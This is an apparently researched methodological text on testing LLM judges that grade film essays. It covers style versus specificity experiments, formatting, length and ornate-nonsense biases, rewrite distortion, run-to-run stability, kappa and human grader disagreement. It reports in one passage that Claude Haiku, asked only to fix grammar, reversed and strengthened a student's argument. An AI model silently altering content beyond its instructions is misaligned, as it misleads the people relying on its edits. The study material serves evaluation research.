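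The expert looked for 40 quotations and found 22, while Gemini 2.5 Pro found 25 of the same 40. But choosing a different passage isn't always a mistake. In an example from *Frankenstein*, the expert and Gemini chose the same reasonable passage, but the critic had used another. A checker that accepts only one expert's evidence will therefore reject some good arguments.

Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026), in *From annotation to reasoning*, propose judging separately whether a response contains errors, how well its evidence supports the interpretation, and how plausible experts find that interpretation. Someone who agrees with Toland that deep focus is realistic could then give Friedkin's expressionist reading a high mark for support and a lower one for plausibility. The proposal fits the procedure here well, but Hershcovich and colleagues say researchers still have to test whether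 experts can make these distinctions reliably.

*KRISTEVA* (Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) can be used to test the checker. It contains 1,331 multiple-choice questions made from college students' close readings of literature, using only essays with good grades. Some questions ask what a stylistic feature is for, and the intended answer is the most reasonable option rather than the only correct one. GPT-4o chose it 66.3% of the time. The paper reports that models trail experienced readers on 10 of the 11 types of question, but that compares the best model with the best of three people on each type. Over all the questions, the people averaged 65.6% and the best model scored 69.7%. A checker that does badly on such questions shouldn't be trusted to decide whether a camera movement supports a reading.

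### When the checker is wrong

In *Reading Subtext*, a Columbia University study, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had nine writers assess model summaries of 25 of their own unpublished stories. Writers usually know their own stories best, and because the stories were unpublished, the models had no published criticism to repeat. The models were GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B, all now very old.

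The writers rated each summary from 1 to 4 on several qualities. Seven of them then marked individual errors, including 64 vague passages, 104 interpretations that the story didn't support and 104 factual errors about characters, events and settings. Llama, the weakest model, produced 70 of the unsupported interpretations. The seven writers found an average of 1.22 unsupported interpretations even in summaries that had received the top rating for analysis. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that the writers may have given high ratings because they were impressed that the models attempted any analysis.

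In *Can AI Understand Literature?* (Young, 2026), Columbia's account of the study, Subbiah compares the best model's chance of giving a reliable analysis to a coin flip. That comparison describes GPT-4 in the winter of 2023–24 and shouldn't be applied to current models.

Automatic checkers overrated how faithful the summaries were to the stories. Claude 2.1 gave 85% of the summaries the top mark for faithfulness, while the writers gave it to 27%. FABLES, which averages verdicts on single claims much as FActScore does, gave all three models 0.99 out of 1, even though the writers had marked 16 factual errors in GPT-4's summaries and 62 in Llama's. Splitting a text into claims doesn't help if the checker accepts nearly all of them.

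Newer checkers vary widely. Foster and colleagues had two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the much smaller Qwen3 14B, score the same 36,227 answers against the expert's answer. They gave the same score 66.5% of the time. One question was about a joke in which a man in a bright shirt gives a woman a gardener's phone number. She asks where he got the number, and he says a vintage shop, as if she meant the shirt. A model explained the joke by inventing a vinyl record with a song about a gardener. Qwen gave this explanation full marks for identifying a double meaning, and Sol gave it zero. Sol also ranked the 17 models almost exactly as human experts did (rank correlation 0.988, against 0.819 for Qwen), although the experts had scored a separate set of answers.

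Even a fairly good checker blurs small differences. If a share t of an essay's claims is true and the checker is right about any claim with probability a, it will on average report

measured share = t × a + (1 − t) × (1 − a).

In the experiment by Zaranis and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 79.8% of single claims correctly when given frames and subtitles. At that accuracy, it would mark about 80% of the claims in passage B as true and about 20% of those in passage C, a clear difference. But it would mark 74% as true in an essay where 90% are true, only six points below a flawless essay. With eight claims per essay, one wrong verdict changes the result by 12.5 points. A checker like this could catch passage C, but someone has to watch the scene to tell which of two mostly accurate essays is more accurate.

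## Testing whether a judge responds to style or to content

Suppose an LLM judge scores passage A above passage B. It may have rewarded A's smoother prose or mistaken A's remark about innocence and experience for insight. The scores can't show which, because the passages differ in both style and content. To find out, an evaluator has to change one while keeping the other fixed.

### Four versions of one paragraph

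The simplest test uses four versions of a text. Two are generic and two are specific, and each kind comes in plain and polished prose. Here is a short invented set about the boarding-house scene:

| | Generic | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The scene is about losing innocence. The camera and the acting both show it. The viewer feels sad for the boy. | The mother signs at the table. The boy is behind her in the window, small but in focus. He is playing and does not know. |
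| Polished | With quiet precision, camera and performance together trace a loss of innocence that leaves the viewer grieving for the boy. | As the mother signs at the table, the boy plays on in the window behind her, small but in focus and unaware. |

The evaluator writes many such sets, has the judge score every text separately and averages the scores for each version. Suppose the averages, out of 10, are as follows:

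| | Generic | Specific | Effect of specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Polished | 7.0 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect of style | 2.0 | 1.5 | |

The style effect is the change in score caused by changing wording, length or formatting while the content stays the same. Here it averages (2.0 + 1.5) ÷ 2 = 1.75 points, while the specificity effect averages (1.0 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75 points. Specific details raise this judge's scores, but polish raises them more than twice as much, so polished generic text scores 7.0, against 6.0 for plain specific text. The gap between those two scores always equals the average style effect minus the average specificity effect, so polished generic text scores higher whenever the average style effect is larger.

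In the table, specificity also raises the score only half as much when the prose is polished. Nearly all current models write polished prose, so the 0.5 would matter most when comparing them.

These effects depend on how much the evaluator changes the text, since a light polish will presumably move the score less than a heavy one. The numbers alone therefore can't prove that the judge overvalues style, but human scores for the same texts provide a comparison. If film scholars gave polish 0.5 points and specificity 3 points, the judge would clearly be weighting the two differently from them. The scoring instructions also matter, because a fluency score should rise with polish but the analysis score in the sample rubric should not.

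The evaluator can test for passage C's fault by adding a third column of texts with false details and giving the judge the shot description.

### A judge can ignore style and still miss the content

A test that changes only an essay's style can't detect whether a judge ignores content. A judge that gave every essay a 7, for example, would get a perfect result. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that most research on judges has this gap. They tested whether judges kept their verdict when only the surface changed and changed it when the content did.

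The researchers used scientific claims as test texts, and the judges had to decide whether each claim went further than its evidence. Some edits changed only the formatting, tone or word order. Others widened what the claim covered, for example from one river basin to all basins, or made it more confident by deleting "may" or adding "substantially". Three annotators compared each original sentence with its edited version without knowing which was which, and the researchers kept only the edits that most annotators thought had the intended effect. Seven LLM judges then graded the sentences, and the researchers turned the grades into verdicts using a cut-off.

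On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of surface edits but changed it after only 31.9% of content edits. All seven judges were more sensitive to a claim's scope than to how confidently it was stated. Extending a claim to another field changed 44.5% of verdicts, while deleting a hedge such as "may" changed 21.0%.

The cut-off explains some of the insensitivity. Chen and colleagues compared the judges at settings where each kept its verdict after at least 90% of the surface edits. A more sensitive setting would presumably have caught more content changes but also raised more false alarms. The edits were also very small, whereas a generic essay differs from a specific one in every sentence. Still, a judge that overlooks a missing "may" could also overlook the difference between suggesting that the framing excludes the boy and asserting it.

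### Formatting and length

Formatting, length, ornate wording and vagueness often occur together in model-written prose, but a judge may respond to one and ignore another. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested formatting and length separately on five judges.

For the formatting test, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced two answers with the same content to each of 50 questions. One was in Markdown, which adds features such as headings, lists and bold type, and the other was in plain prose. The judges saw each pair in both orders and could call it a tie. The style effect was

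share of verdicts for the formatted answer − share for the plain one.

If a judge never chose a tie, a score of +0.76 would mean that it picked the formatted answer 88% of the time.

For the length test, Soumik paired short answers, averaging 64 words, with versions expanded to an average of 178 words, mostly with filler. A positive score means the judge preferred the longer answer.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) studied 21 judges, including the same five, in *Reliability without Validity*. They used 2,391 pairs of ordinary chatbot answers from a benchmark called MT-Bench and calculated the correlation between the difference in length between the two answers and the judge's verdict. The last column of the table shows their results.

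| Judge | Formatting, all topics (Soumik) | Formatting, creative writing (Soumik) | Added filler (Soumik) | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.40 | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 0.00 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.10 | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.45 | −0.04 | 0.0031 |

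Four of the five judges strongly preferred formatted answers overall. To see whether people shared this preference, Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while the same four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. GPT-4o, the fifth judge, chose it 53% of the time.

The human figure is rough because the two annotators agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce, and a percentage based on 60 verdicts can easily be off by 12 points. An error that large would account for nearly all of the difference between the human figure and that of the least biased of the four judges, but much less of the difference for the most biased judge.

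The creative-writing column is more relevant to film essays, and its effects are much smaller. Headings and lists probably help more in a set of instructions than in continuous prose. But each figure in that column comes from only ten questions, so it is an unreliable guide to any one judge. Evaluators can avoid most of the problem by removing headings, lists and bold type from every essay before judging, although wording will still have an effect.

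The two studies seem to disagree about length. Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges, including models from early 2026. They contrast this with research from 2023, in which length and style accounted for 20% to 40% of the variation in judges' verdicts. In Soumik's test, three judges still clearly preferred answers padded with filler.

Part of the explanation may be that the studies measured different things. A correlation between length and score across ordinary answers mixes useful length with padding, so it could be close to zero for a judge that rewards extra information and penalises filler. All five of Soumik's judges rewarded useful length, choosing a complete answer over a copy cut off at about 40% of its length at least 88% of the time.

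But the correlations are also suspiciously small. Even if length had no effect, random variation across 2,391 pairs would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction (1/√2,391), and the largest of the 21 is half that size. Norman and colleagues presented each pair in both orders, so the calculation may have made the length effects in the two orders cancel out. Other evidence about MT-Bench suggests that the judges' verdicts would probably show some connection with length. Chen and colleagues found that a method using only surface features could reproduce 67.4% of the benchmark's human votes, and the 21 judges agreed with those votes 79% to 85% of the time when ties were left out.

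Norman and colleagues warn that they used only one set of instructions and one measure of length. Their result is some evidence that judges have become less sensitive to length since 2023, but it doesn't show that padding no longer raises scores. Requiring every essay to have about the same number of words, as the sample assignment does, makes it unnecessary to know whether judges still reward length.

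### Ornate wording

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested whether elaborate language could score well even when it made no sense, as The Star reports in *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*. He began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions with references to the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon. OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 rated the literary quality of these versions out of 10.

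The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning turned on. One of the highly rated texts began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash". Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower the models' assessment of it.

The experiment recalls the BABEL essays that fooled earlier scoring software, but the models tested here are far more capable. The meaning disappears as the wording becomes more ornate, so the experiment doesn't isolate style, though if anything that makes the result more worrying. However, the models were rating literary quality, and some experimental poetry is also hard to make sense of. A judge might score more strictly if it were instructed to check whether a text explained a camera movement.

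Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in the research, told AFP that people may not be so different from language models. The earlier finding that general readers enjoyed GPT-4o's stories more than prize-winning ones partly supports him, although those stories made sense. People would have to rate Heilig's sentences to settle the question.

After Heilig described a similar experiment in August 2025, GPT began calling some of his phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspected that OpenAI had trained the model to recognise them. Any published test can have this problem, so evaluators should keep their test texts private and replace them from time to time.

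Ordinary polishing has a smaller effect. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated peer review of machine-learning papers, and its updated version uses GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro as reviewers. In one test, a language model rewrote human-written papers paragraph by paragraph, with instructions to preserve the content. Polishing 40% of the text raised the average review score from 5.69 to 5.94 out of 10. This gain is far smaller than the invented 1.75, but it could decide a borderline case because the simulation accepted papers with an average score of 6 or more.

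The reviewers also scored papers written entirely by models 0.14 to 0.33 points higher than human papers on the same topics, even though the model-written papers contained experimental results that the software had predicted rather than measured. Li and colleagues then had two people compare each of the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in favour of the model-written paper, without telling them who had written which. These judges chose the human paper 56.7% of the time and the model's 33.3%.

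That is only 17 verdicts against 10, with three ties, and the researchers had picked the pairs where the software was most likely to have overrated the model's paper. The papers being compared also had different ideas, so the comparison can't show that style caused the disagreement. The polishing test tests the effect of style more directly, provided the rewriting preserved the content.

### Style against substance

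In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested style against substance by having the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite 600 research ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences. Their benchmark, SciStyleBench, includes versions that keep the idea but make it sound grander, more confident or more novel, and others that change the idea by adding useful information or introducing a logical flaw. The version closest to passage A, called Hollow, keeps the persuasive language but lacks the supporting substance.

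The judges scored each version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. They did this once with no background reading, once with papers from the same field and once with papers chosen for the particular idea. Ji and colleagues calculated three measures:

- **Style bias** is the average difference between the score of a restyled idea and that of a simple paraphrase, ignoring which is higher.
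- **Substance recognition** is the share of pairs in which the idea with more substance scores higher.
- **Adversarial win rate** is the share of pairs in which a strong idea in plain language outscores a weak one in persuasive language.

Across four general-purpose judges, the style bias averaged 0.566 points. Substance recognition was 50.4%, and the adversarial win rate was 55.4%. Changing the style also replaced 4.6% of the top five ideas in the ranking and 15.9% of the top 30.

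These averages are probably less damning than the paper's title suggests, even though they look like guessing. A tie counts as a failure in both percentages, so a judge that often gives two ideas the same score can fall below 50% without preferring the weaker one. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, also lowers the averages considerably. Without it, substance recognition is about 62% and the adversarial win rate is 70%. The style bias figure is uncertain too, because it ignores direction and so counts random variation between scores as bias.

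| Judge | Adversarial win rate across the three settings |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 85% to 94% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 52% to 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42% to 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% to 25% |

The smaller Qwen model did much better than the larger one, so an evaluator can't assume that a bigger judge will resist persuasive language better. None of the four is among the strongest current models.

Ji and colleagues also found a real example of the judge that gives everything the same score. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, had a style bias of only 0.078 when it received papers from the same field, so anyone who measured only style bias would have considered it an excellent judge. But it never scored the stronger idea higher in either of the other tests.

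Ji and colleagues found that having the general-purpose judges consider the influence of style before scoring helped little. The style bias was 0.581, slightly worse than before, and the other two measures rose only to 55.1% and 57.1%. Training a separate model to describe each text's style and giving that description to the judge worked much better. Substance recognition rose to 75.9% and the adversarial win rate to 89.9%, although the style bias fell only to 0.501.

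Soumik had more success with a simple instruction to analyse the answers step by step, which reduced the formatting effect from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But adding a rubric and averaging over both orders left the effect for Claude at 0.73, so an evaluator should test the final instructions rather than assume a longer prompt will help.

### Which experiments test generic prose

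Most of these experiments provide little evidence about whether a judge prefers generic analysis to specific analysis. The formatting, padding and polishing experiments test style. Heilig's experiment compares plain text that makes sense with ornate nonsense, rather than a true generality with a concrete observation.

The edits by Chen and colleagues that widen a claim come closer, since a statement about all basins is less specific than a statement about one. But the judges had to decide whether the claim went beyond its evidence, and a generic film essay can stay within its evidence by claiming almost nothing.

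The Hollow texts are closer still, but they don't complete the two-by-two test. SciStyleBench presents substantial ideas in both plain and persuasive language but hollow ideas only in persuasive language, so it can't be used to calculate how much persuasive language adds to the score of an empty idea. The substance recognition figure also combines the Hollow texts with the flawed and enriched ones, so it doesn't measure the response to emptiness alone.

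The most direct evidence is still the vagueness experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, in which LLM judges chose the vague answer more often than people did. Moëll also changed specificity, by removing concrete images from fiction, but tested only five passages. Neither study used film essays, so an evaluator who wants to know how a particular judge would treat passages A and B has to run the test on film writing.

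### When a new style changes the meaning

The test works only if the plain and polished versions have the same content. A language model can produce thousands of rewrites cheaply, but it often changes the content as well as the style.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examines 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. The researchers had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku edit the essays in several ways, including making minimal edits and correcting only the grammar.

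In one essay, the student had written that the advantages did not outweigh the disadvantages, so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku was supposed to correct only the grammar, but it reversed the reason to say that the disadvantages did not outweigh the advantages, made the conclusion definite, and added that the country should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently. A judge that gave this version a different score might be responding to any of these changes.

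Even the minimally edited essays had 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. Abdulhai and colleagues also mapped the essays by meaning and found that the models' edits moved them further than the students' own revisions did, mostly in the same direction. An essay's position on such a map depends partly on its wording, so these distances are weaker evidence of a changed argument than the altered conclusions are. The models were also given an expert's comments on each essay, some about content, and may have acted on them despite being told to make only small changes.

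When Chen and colleagues had a model make sentences longer without changing the claim, it added phrases such as "as is well known", which sound like padding but assert something new. For 67.4% of 46 edits to length, most annotators thought the claim had changed. Revising the instructions three times didn't solve the problem, but a program that rejected phrases on a fixed list reduced the figure to 10.9%.

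Even then, the annotators disagreed about edits that named something more precisely. One of the three usually thought such an edit changed the claim, and the other two almost never did. For film essays, these edits should count as changes of content, because the test is meant to measure specificity and "the financier Thatcher" is more specific than "Thatcher".

More elaborate styles are harder to produce without changing the idea. When two annotators checked rewrites from SciStyleBench, they found that 97.5% of the simple paraphrases preserved the idea, compared with 87.5% of the rewrites that combined grand language, claims of novelty and practical promise. The invented set at the start of this section has a similar flaw, because the polished generic version credits the film with "quiet precision" and the plain version doesn't.

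A few accidental changes in content won't ruin a test that finds a large style effect. If polishing accidentally adds content worth 0.75 points to 67.4% of the texts, the measured style effect will be about 0.5 points too high. If this happens in only 10.9% of them, the error is about 0.08 points, which is small compared with an effect of 1.75 points but nearly as large as an effect of 0.1.

### Checking the rewrites

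Before any rewriting, the evaluator should list the claims each text must contain, with the level of confidence for each. The evaluator should also take the specific details from the shot description, so that the rewriting model doesn't have to invent any.

Next, the evaluator has the model rewrite the text from the list and uses software to reject unwanted additions, such as "clearly", "masterfully" and "as is well known". The plain and polished versions should both go through the same model, because otherwise the comparison will also reflect any other changes the model makes whenever it rewrites a text. All four versions should be about the same length.

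Software can flag a rewrite that replaces unusually many words, but it can't confirm that the meaning is intact. "The benefits outweigh the risks" and "the risks outweigh the benefits" contain the same words. At least two people should therefore compare each pair without knowing which version is the original. They should look for claims the rewrite added, removed, strengthened or weakened, and for new praise of the film. The evaluator discards the pairs that fail and reports how many failed for each style. If ornate rewrites fail much more often than plain ones, the ornate rewrites that remain may be unusually mild, and the test will probably underestimate the effect of ornate prose.

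## Measuring how far scores repeat

Suppose a judge scores passage B above passage A, and both are about the same film. The evaluator still has to test whether the judge would do so again, whether a reworded rubric would change the result and whether a second judge would agree. Each test changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed. Even if the result holds in all three, the model that wrote B might do worse when writing about another film.

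| What changes | What stays the same | What to calculate |
|---|---|---|
| The run | Judge, instructions and essays | How often two runs disagree, or how far repeated scores spread |
| The wording of the instructions | Judge, criteria and essays | How many verdicts change, using several runs for each wording |
| The judge | Instructions and essays | Agreement corrected for chance, and any change in the ranking |
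| The assignments | Judge, instructions and competing models | A confidence interval for the win rate or average lead |

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times each. Differences between the essays and their topics accounted for about 60% of the variation in scores. Another 32% came from differences in how strict the judges were overall and from their disagreements about particular essays. Only 7.8% came from repeating the same request, so switching judges would usually change an essay's score more than rerunning the same judge would.

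The strictest judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the essays 219 points lower on average than the most lenient, Llama 3.3 70B, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. This gap doesn't affect a ranking if one judge scores every essay, but it matters when an evaluator compares a new model's scores with last year's and the judge has since changed. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average by 133 points. The evaluator can detect such shifts by rescoring a fixed set of essays with each new version of the judge. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five version changes.

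### The same judge on another run

Language models normally choose each word with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature 0, the model takes the most probable next word, so the same request should in theory always produce the same verdict.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each, for 29 tasks. For each task,

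flip rate = 1 − (votes for the most common verdict ÷ all votes).

If a judge chooses one answer 43 times and the other 7 times, the flip rate is 14%. The average across tasks and judges was 13.6% at the default temperature of 1. At temperature 0, the rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. The order of the two answers also varied between runs, so some of the flips may reflect position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the order.

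The judges almost always repeated their verdicts on 14 of the tasks, where the flip rate averaged 2.9%, but on the other 15 it averaged 23.6%. Yagubyan chose pairs in which both answers were good, which makes this a severe test, but essays by two leading models may be just as close in quality.

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs helps up to a point. A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. It took about 3 votes to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. For the less stable tasks, even 50 votes were not enough to reach 95%. This is expected for close pairs. If a judge chooses essay B 60% of the time, the majority of 11 independent votes will favour B only about 75% of the time. An evaluator could instead record the result as 60%, which shows that the essays were nearly tied.

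Unstable verdicts don't necessarily change which model wins. In one experiment from *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two smaller Gemini models on 50 prompts, ten times each, at the lowest temperature. On average, two runs disagreed on 6.4% of the prompts, but all ten runs produced the same overall winner. Verdicts changed on only ten of the prompts, and the stable verdicts on the other 40 probably decided the result.

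The most severe failure comes from an experiment that never reached its main question. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) wanted to know whether an LLM could tell from part of an arithmetic solution whether the final answer would be right. They first had to show that the LLM's readings were stable, and they fixed the required levels before collecting data. When they repeated requests in the same session, the two rankings of the solutions had a rank correlation of 0.40, below the required 0.90. In a second attempt with a different method, they sent identical requests again the next day, and agreement was 0.78, below the required 0.99.

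Zhu and Zhang's records covered 52,988 attempted requests and showed no technical fault. Repeats on the same day agreed about as well as repeats on different days (0.805 against 0.800), so overnight changes to the model can't be the main explanation. A more likely cause is that providers process many users' requests together in batches. The size of the batch can slightly alter the calculations, and if two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses. Zhu and Zhang also ran a model on their own server with software designed to prevent this. The software helped while the server was quiet, but heavy traffic raised disagreement 8.4-fold.

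The solutions they ranked were almost exactly tied, so a judge should be much more consistent when one film essay is clearly better than another. The more general lesson is to run a small pilot first. They estimated that about 2% of the requests would have been enough to show that neither target was achievable.

Scores can also repeat because the judge makes very few distinctions. In a study of law exams discussed below, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5 out of 10. Such a judge may repeat its scores well because most differences in quality are too small to move an answer from one score to the other.

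### The same criteria in different words

Yagubyan wrote a second prompt asking for the same comparison in different words. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases, even though each verdict came from 20 runs. Some of these changes could still be due to chance, since a majority of 20 votes is unstable when a pair is close.

Smaller edits can matter too. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) introduced typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms into judge prompts. They used a statistical model to estimate each text's quality from all its scores, then measured the spread in estimated quality among texts with the same score. If the wording doesn't matter, that spread should be about the same for every version of the prompt, and the researchers accepted up to 10% variation.

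When GPT-4o rated summaries, the variation was 5% or 6% for relevance, factual consistency and fluency, but 29% for coherence. For GPT-4o mini, it was 6% for coherence and 92% for factual consistency. Passing the test on one criterion is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass on the others, so a model that judges film essays needs separate tests for evidence, explanation and fluency.

An evaluator can write two or three versions of the rubric, ask someone to confirm that the versions mean the same thing, and score the same essays with each. If the models' ranking changes, the evaluator should report that instead of choosing one version. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) offers free software from RAND that generates tests for a particular judge and rubric.

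### Correcting agreement for chance

Two judges can agree often simply because both usually give the same verdict. Suppose they each compare a polished essay with a plain one in 100 pairs:

| | Second judge: polished | Second judge: plain |
|---|---|---|
| First judge: polished | 70 | 10 |
| First judge: plain | 10 | 10 |

Two judges each prefer the polished essay in 80 of 100 pairs, and they agree with each other on 80 pairs. If each judge instead picked the polished essay at random 80% of the time, without reading the essays, both would pick it in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and both would pick the plain one in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% of pairs by chance.

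Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Here it is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, so the judges achieved 37.5% of the agreement possible beyond chance.

Kappa can understate agreement when one verdict dominates. If each judge chose the polished essay in 95 of 100 pairs and they agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 90.5% and kappa would be slightly below zero. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out for this reason and reports raw agreement alongside two alternatives. One of them, PABAK, sets chance agreement on a two-way choice at 50%, which gives 0.60 for the 100 pairs in the table. Printing the whole table is safer than relying on any single number, because readers can see how often each judge chose the polished essay.

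Kappa also can't detect a bias that the judges share. If both had chosen the polished essay in the same 80 pairs, kappa would be a perfect 1.

### The 21-judge study

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges. On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with human verdicts was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points higher than their kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge with the highest kappa, had 84.9% raw agreement but a kappa of 0.511.

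Chance agreement, the researchers' explanation for the gap, can account for only part of it. If the three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and correcting 84.9% for it would give a kappa of about 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. The raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa counts ties as a third verdict, so a judge that picks a winner in those pairs lowers only kappa. An evaluator should calculate both figures from the same pairs.

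The judges' ranking also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but fell 15 places to 20th on JudgeBench, where each pair has an objectively correct answer. The paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places. The 21 judges' kappas on MT-Bench were so close that a small difference could move a judge several places, which makes the shifts look larger. But Llama's raw agreement also fell, from 84.1% to 66.4%. A judge that predicts people's preferences well may be much worse at identifying a correct answer, and judging film essays requires some of both skills.

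High repeatability doesn't rule out bias, since a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Two of the judges were both highly repeatable and clearly biased. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for repeatability, where 1 would be perfect. When the researchers showed it each pair in both orders, one position won about 69% of the time instead of 50%. Swapping the order changed 18.9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 36.7% on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same problem to a lesser degree.

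A good judge can be stable and show little position bias. Swapping the order of the two answers changed only 3.8% of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts on MT-Bench and 2.2% on JudgeBench. Evaluators should still show every pair in both orders, since this takes only one extra request per pair.

### Agreement within one point

Nayeem and colleagues reported 98.4% agreement within one point, but this is a lenient measure on a scale that runs only from 1 to 5. A judge that gave every text a 3 would be within one point of every score from 2 to 4.

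Suppose two judges assign scores at random, each giving 5% of texts a 2, 60% a 3 and 35% a 4. Their scores differ by more than one point only when one judge gives a 2 and the other a 4, which happens 2 × 0.05 × 0.35 = 3.5% of the time. They would therefore score within one point of each other 96.5% of the time, even though their scores contain no information about the texts.

The real judges may have agreed much better than that, but this measure can't show it. It also can't confirm a ranking, because a second judge could score every text within one point of the first and still reverse the order of the top two models, which are only 0.02 points apart. More useful measures would be how often the scores match exactly, a kappa weighted to penalise larger differences more, and each judge's ranking of the models.

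### Human graders disagree too

The Educational Testing Service, a US testing organisation, published a study of how readers graded student writing for college admission. *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) compared the grades that many readers gave to the same papers. More than half of the variation in the grades came from random error or the readers' individual preferences.

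The corresponding figure for the 12 LLM judges of the Brazilian essays was about 40%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the share depends on how much the essays differ, but people were clearly not a perfect standard either. Training and a common rubric can make human raters more consistent. On four sets of US student essays, Sunkavalli found that two trained raters differed in average strictness by only about 1% of the scale, while the strictest and most lenient LLM judges differed by 15% to 33%.

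*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best recent evidence for LLM judges. The researchers used 631 answers by German students of economics and medicine, which two to five people had marked on 103 criteria. When they replaced one of those people with the best combination of model and prompt, agreement among the raters stayed the same or improved on 91 of the criteria. But they chose that combination after trying 523 prompt configurations across 15 models, so some of its success may be luck. An evaluator who selects a judge this way should test it again on essays not used in the selection.

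Disagreement between experts can also come from a gap in the rubric. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 LLM judges marked the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Each marker received the question, the official marking rules and the correct answer.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works with numerical scores and more than two judges. On the ten answers to two of the questions, alpha was 0.75 among the examiners and also among three leading LLM judges. The examiners agreed less on the third question. Three candidates had reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive legal provision, and the rules didn't say how to mark that. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 out of 10, and the other two gave them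 between 6 and 8.

Most of the LLM judges agreed with the lenient examiners. Of the 26 judges, 22 gave the three answers an average of at least 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, with an average of 2.33, and even it gave one of the answers 5.5. Over all 15 answers, the three leading LLM judges had an alpha of 0.77, compared with 0.36 for the examiners.

The LLM judges were more consistent, but almost none of them followed a reading of the rules that a qualified examiner considered correct. Someone who saw only those two numbers might miss this and conclude that the LLM judges were better. With only three disputed answers and one dissenting examiner, the study can't show how common this problem is. A film rubric could easily have a similar gap, for example if it didn't say how to mark a convincing reading that omits the most important shot. Asking the human judges why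 they disagreed would reveal the gap, but adding more LLM judges would probably hide it.

### How many assignments are enough

A model's results also depend on which films and questions the evaluator happens to choose. If it wins a share p of n independent assignments, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a model with a 62% win rate on 40 assignments, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38/40), or about 15 points. The interval runs from 47% to 77%. It includes 50%, so the data are compatible with two equally good models. Narrowing the margin to 5 points requires

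n = 1.96² × 0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 360 assignments.

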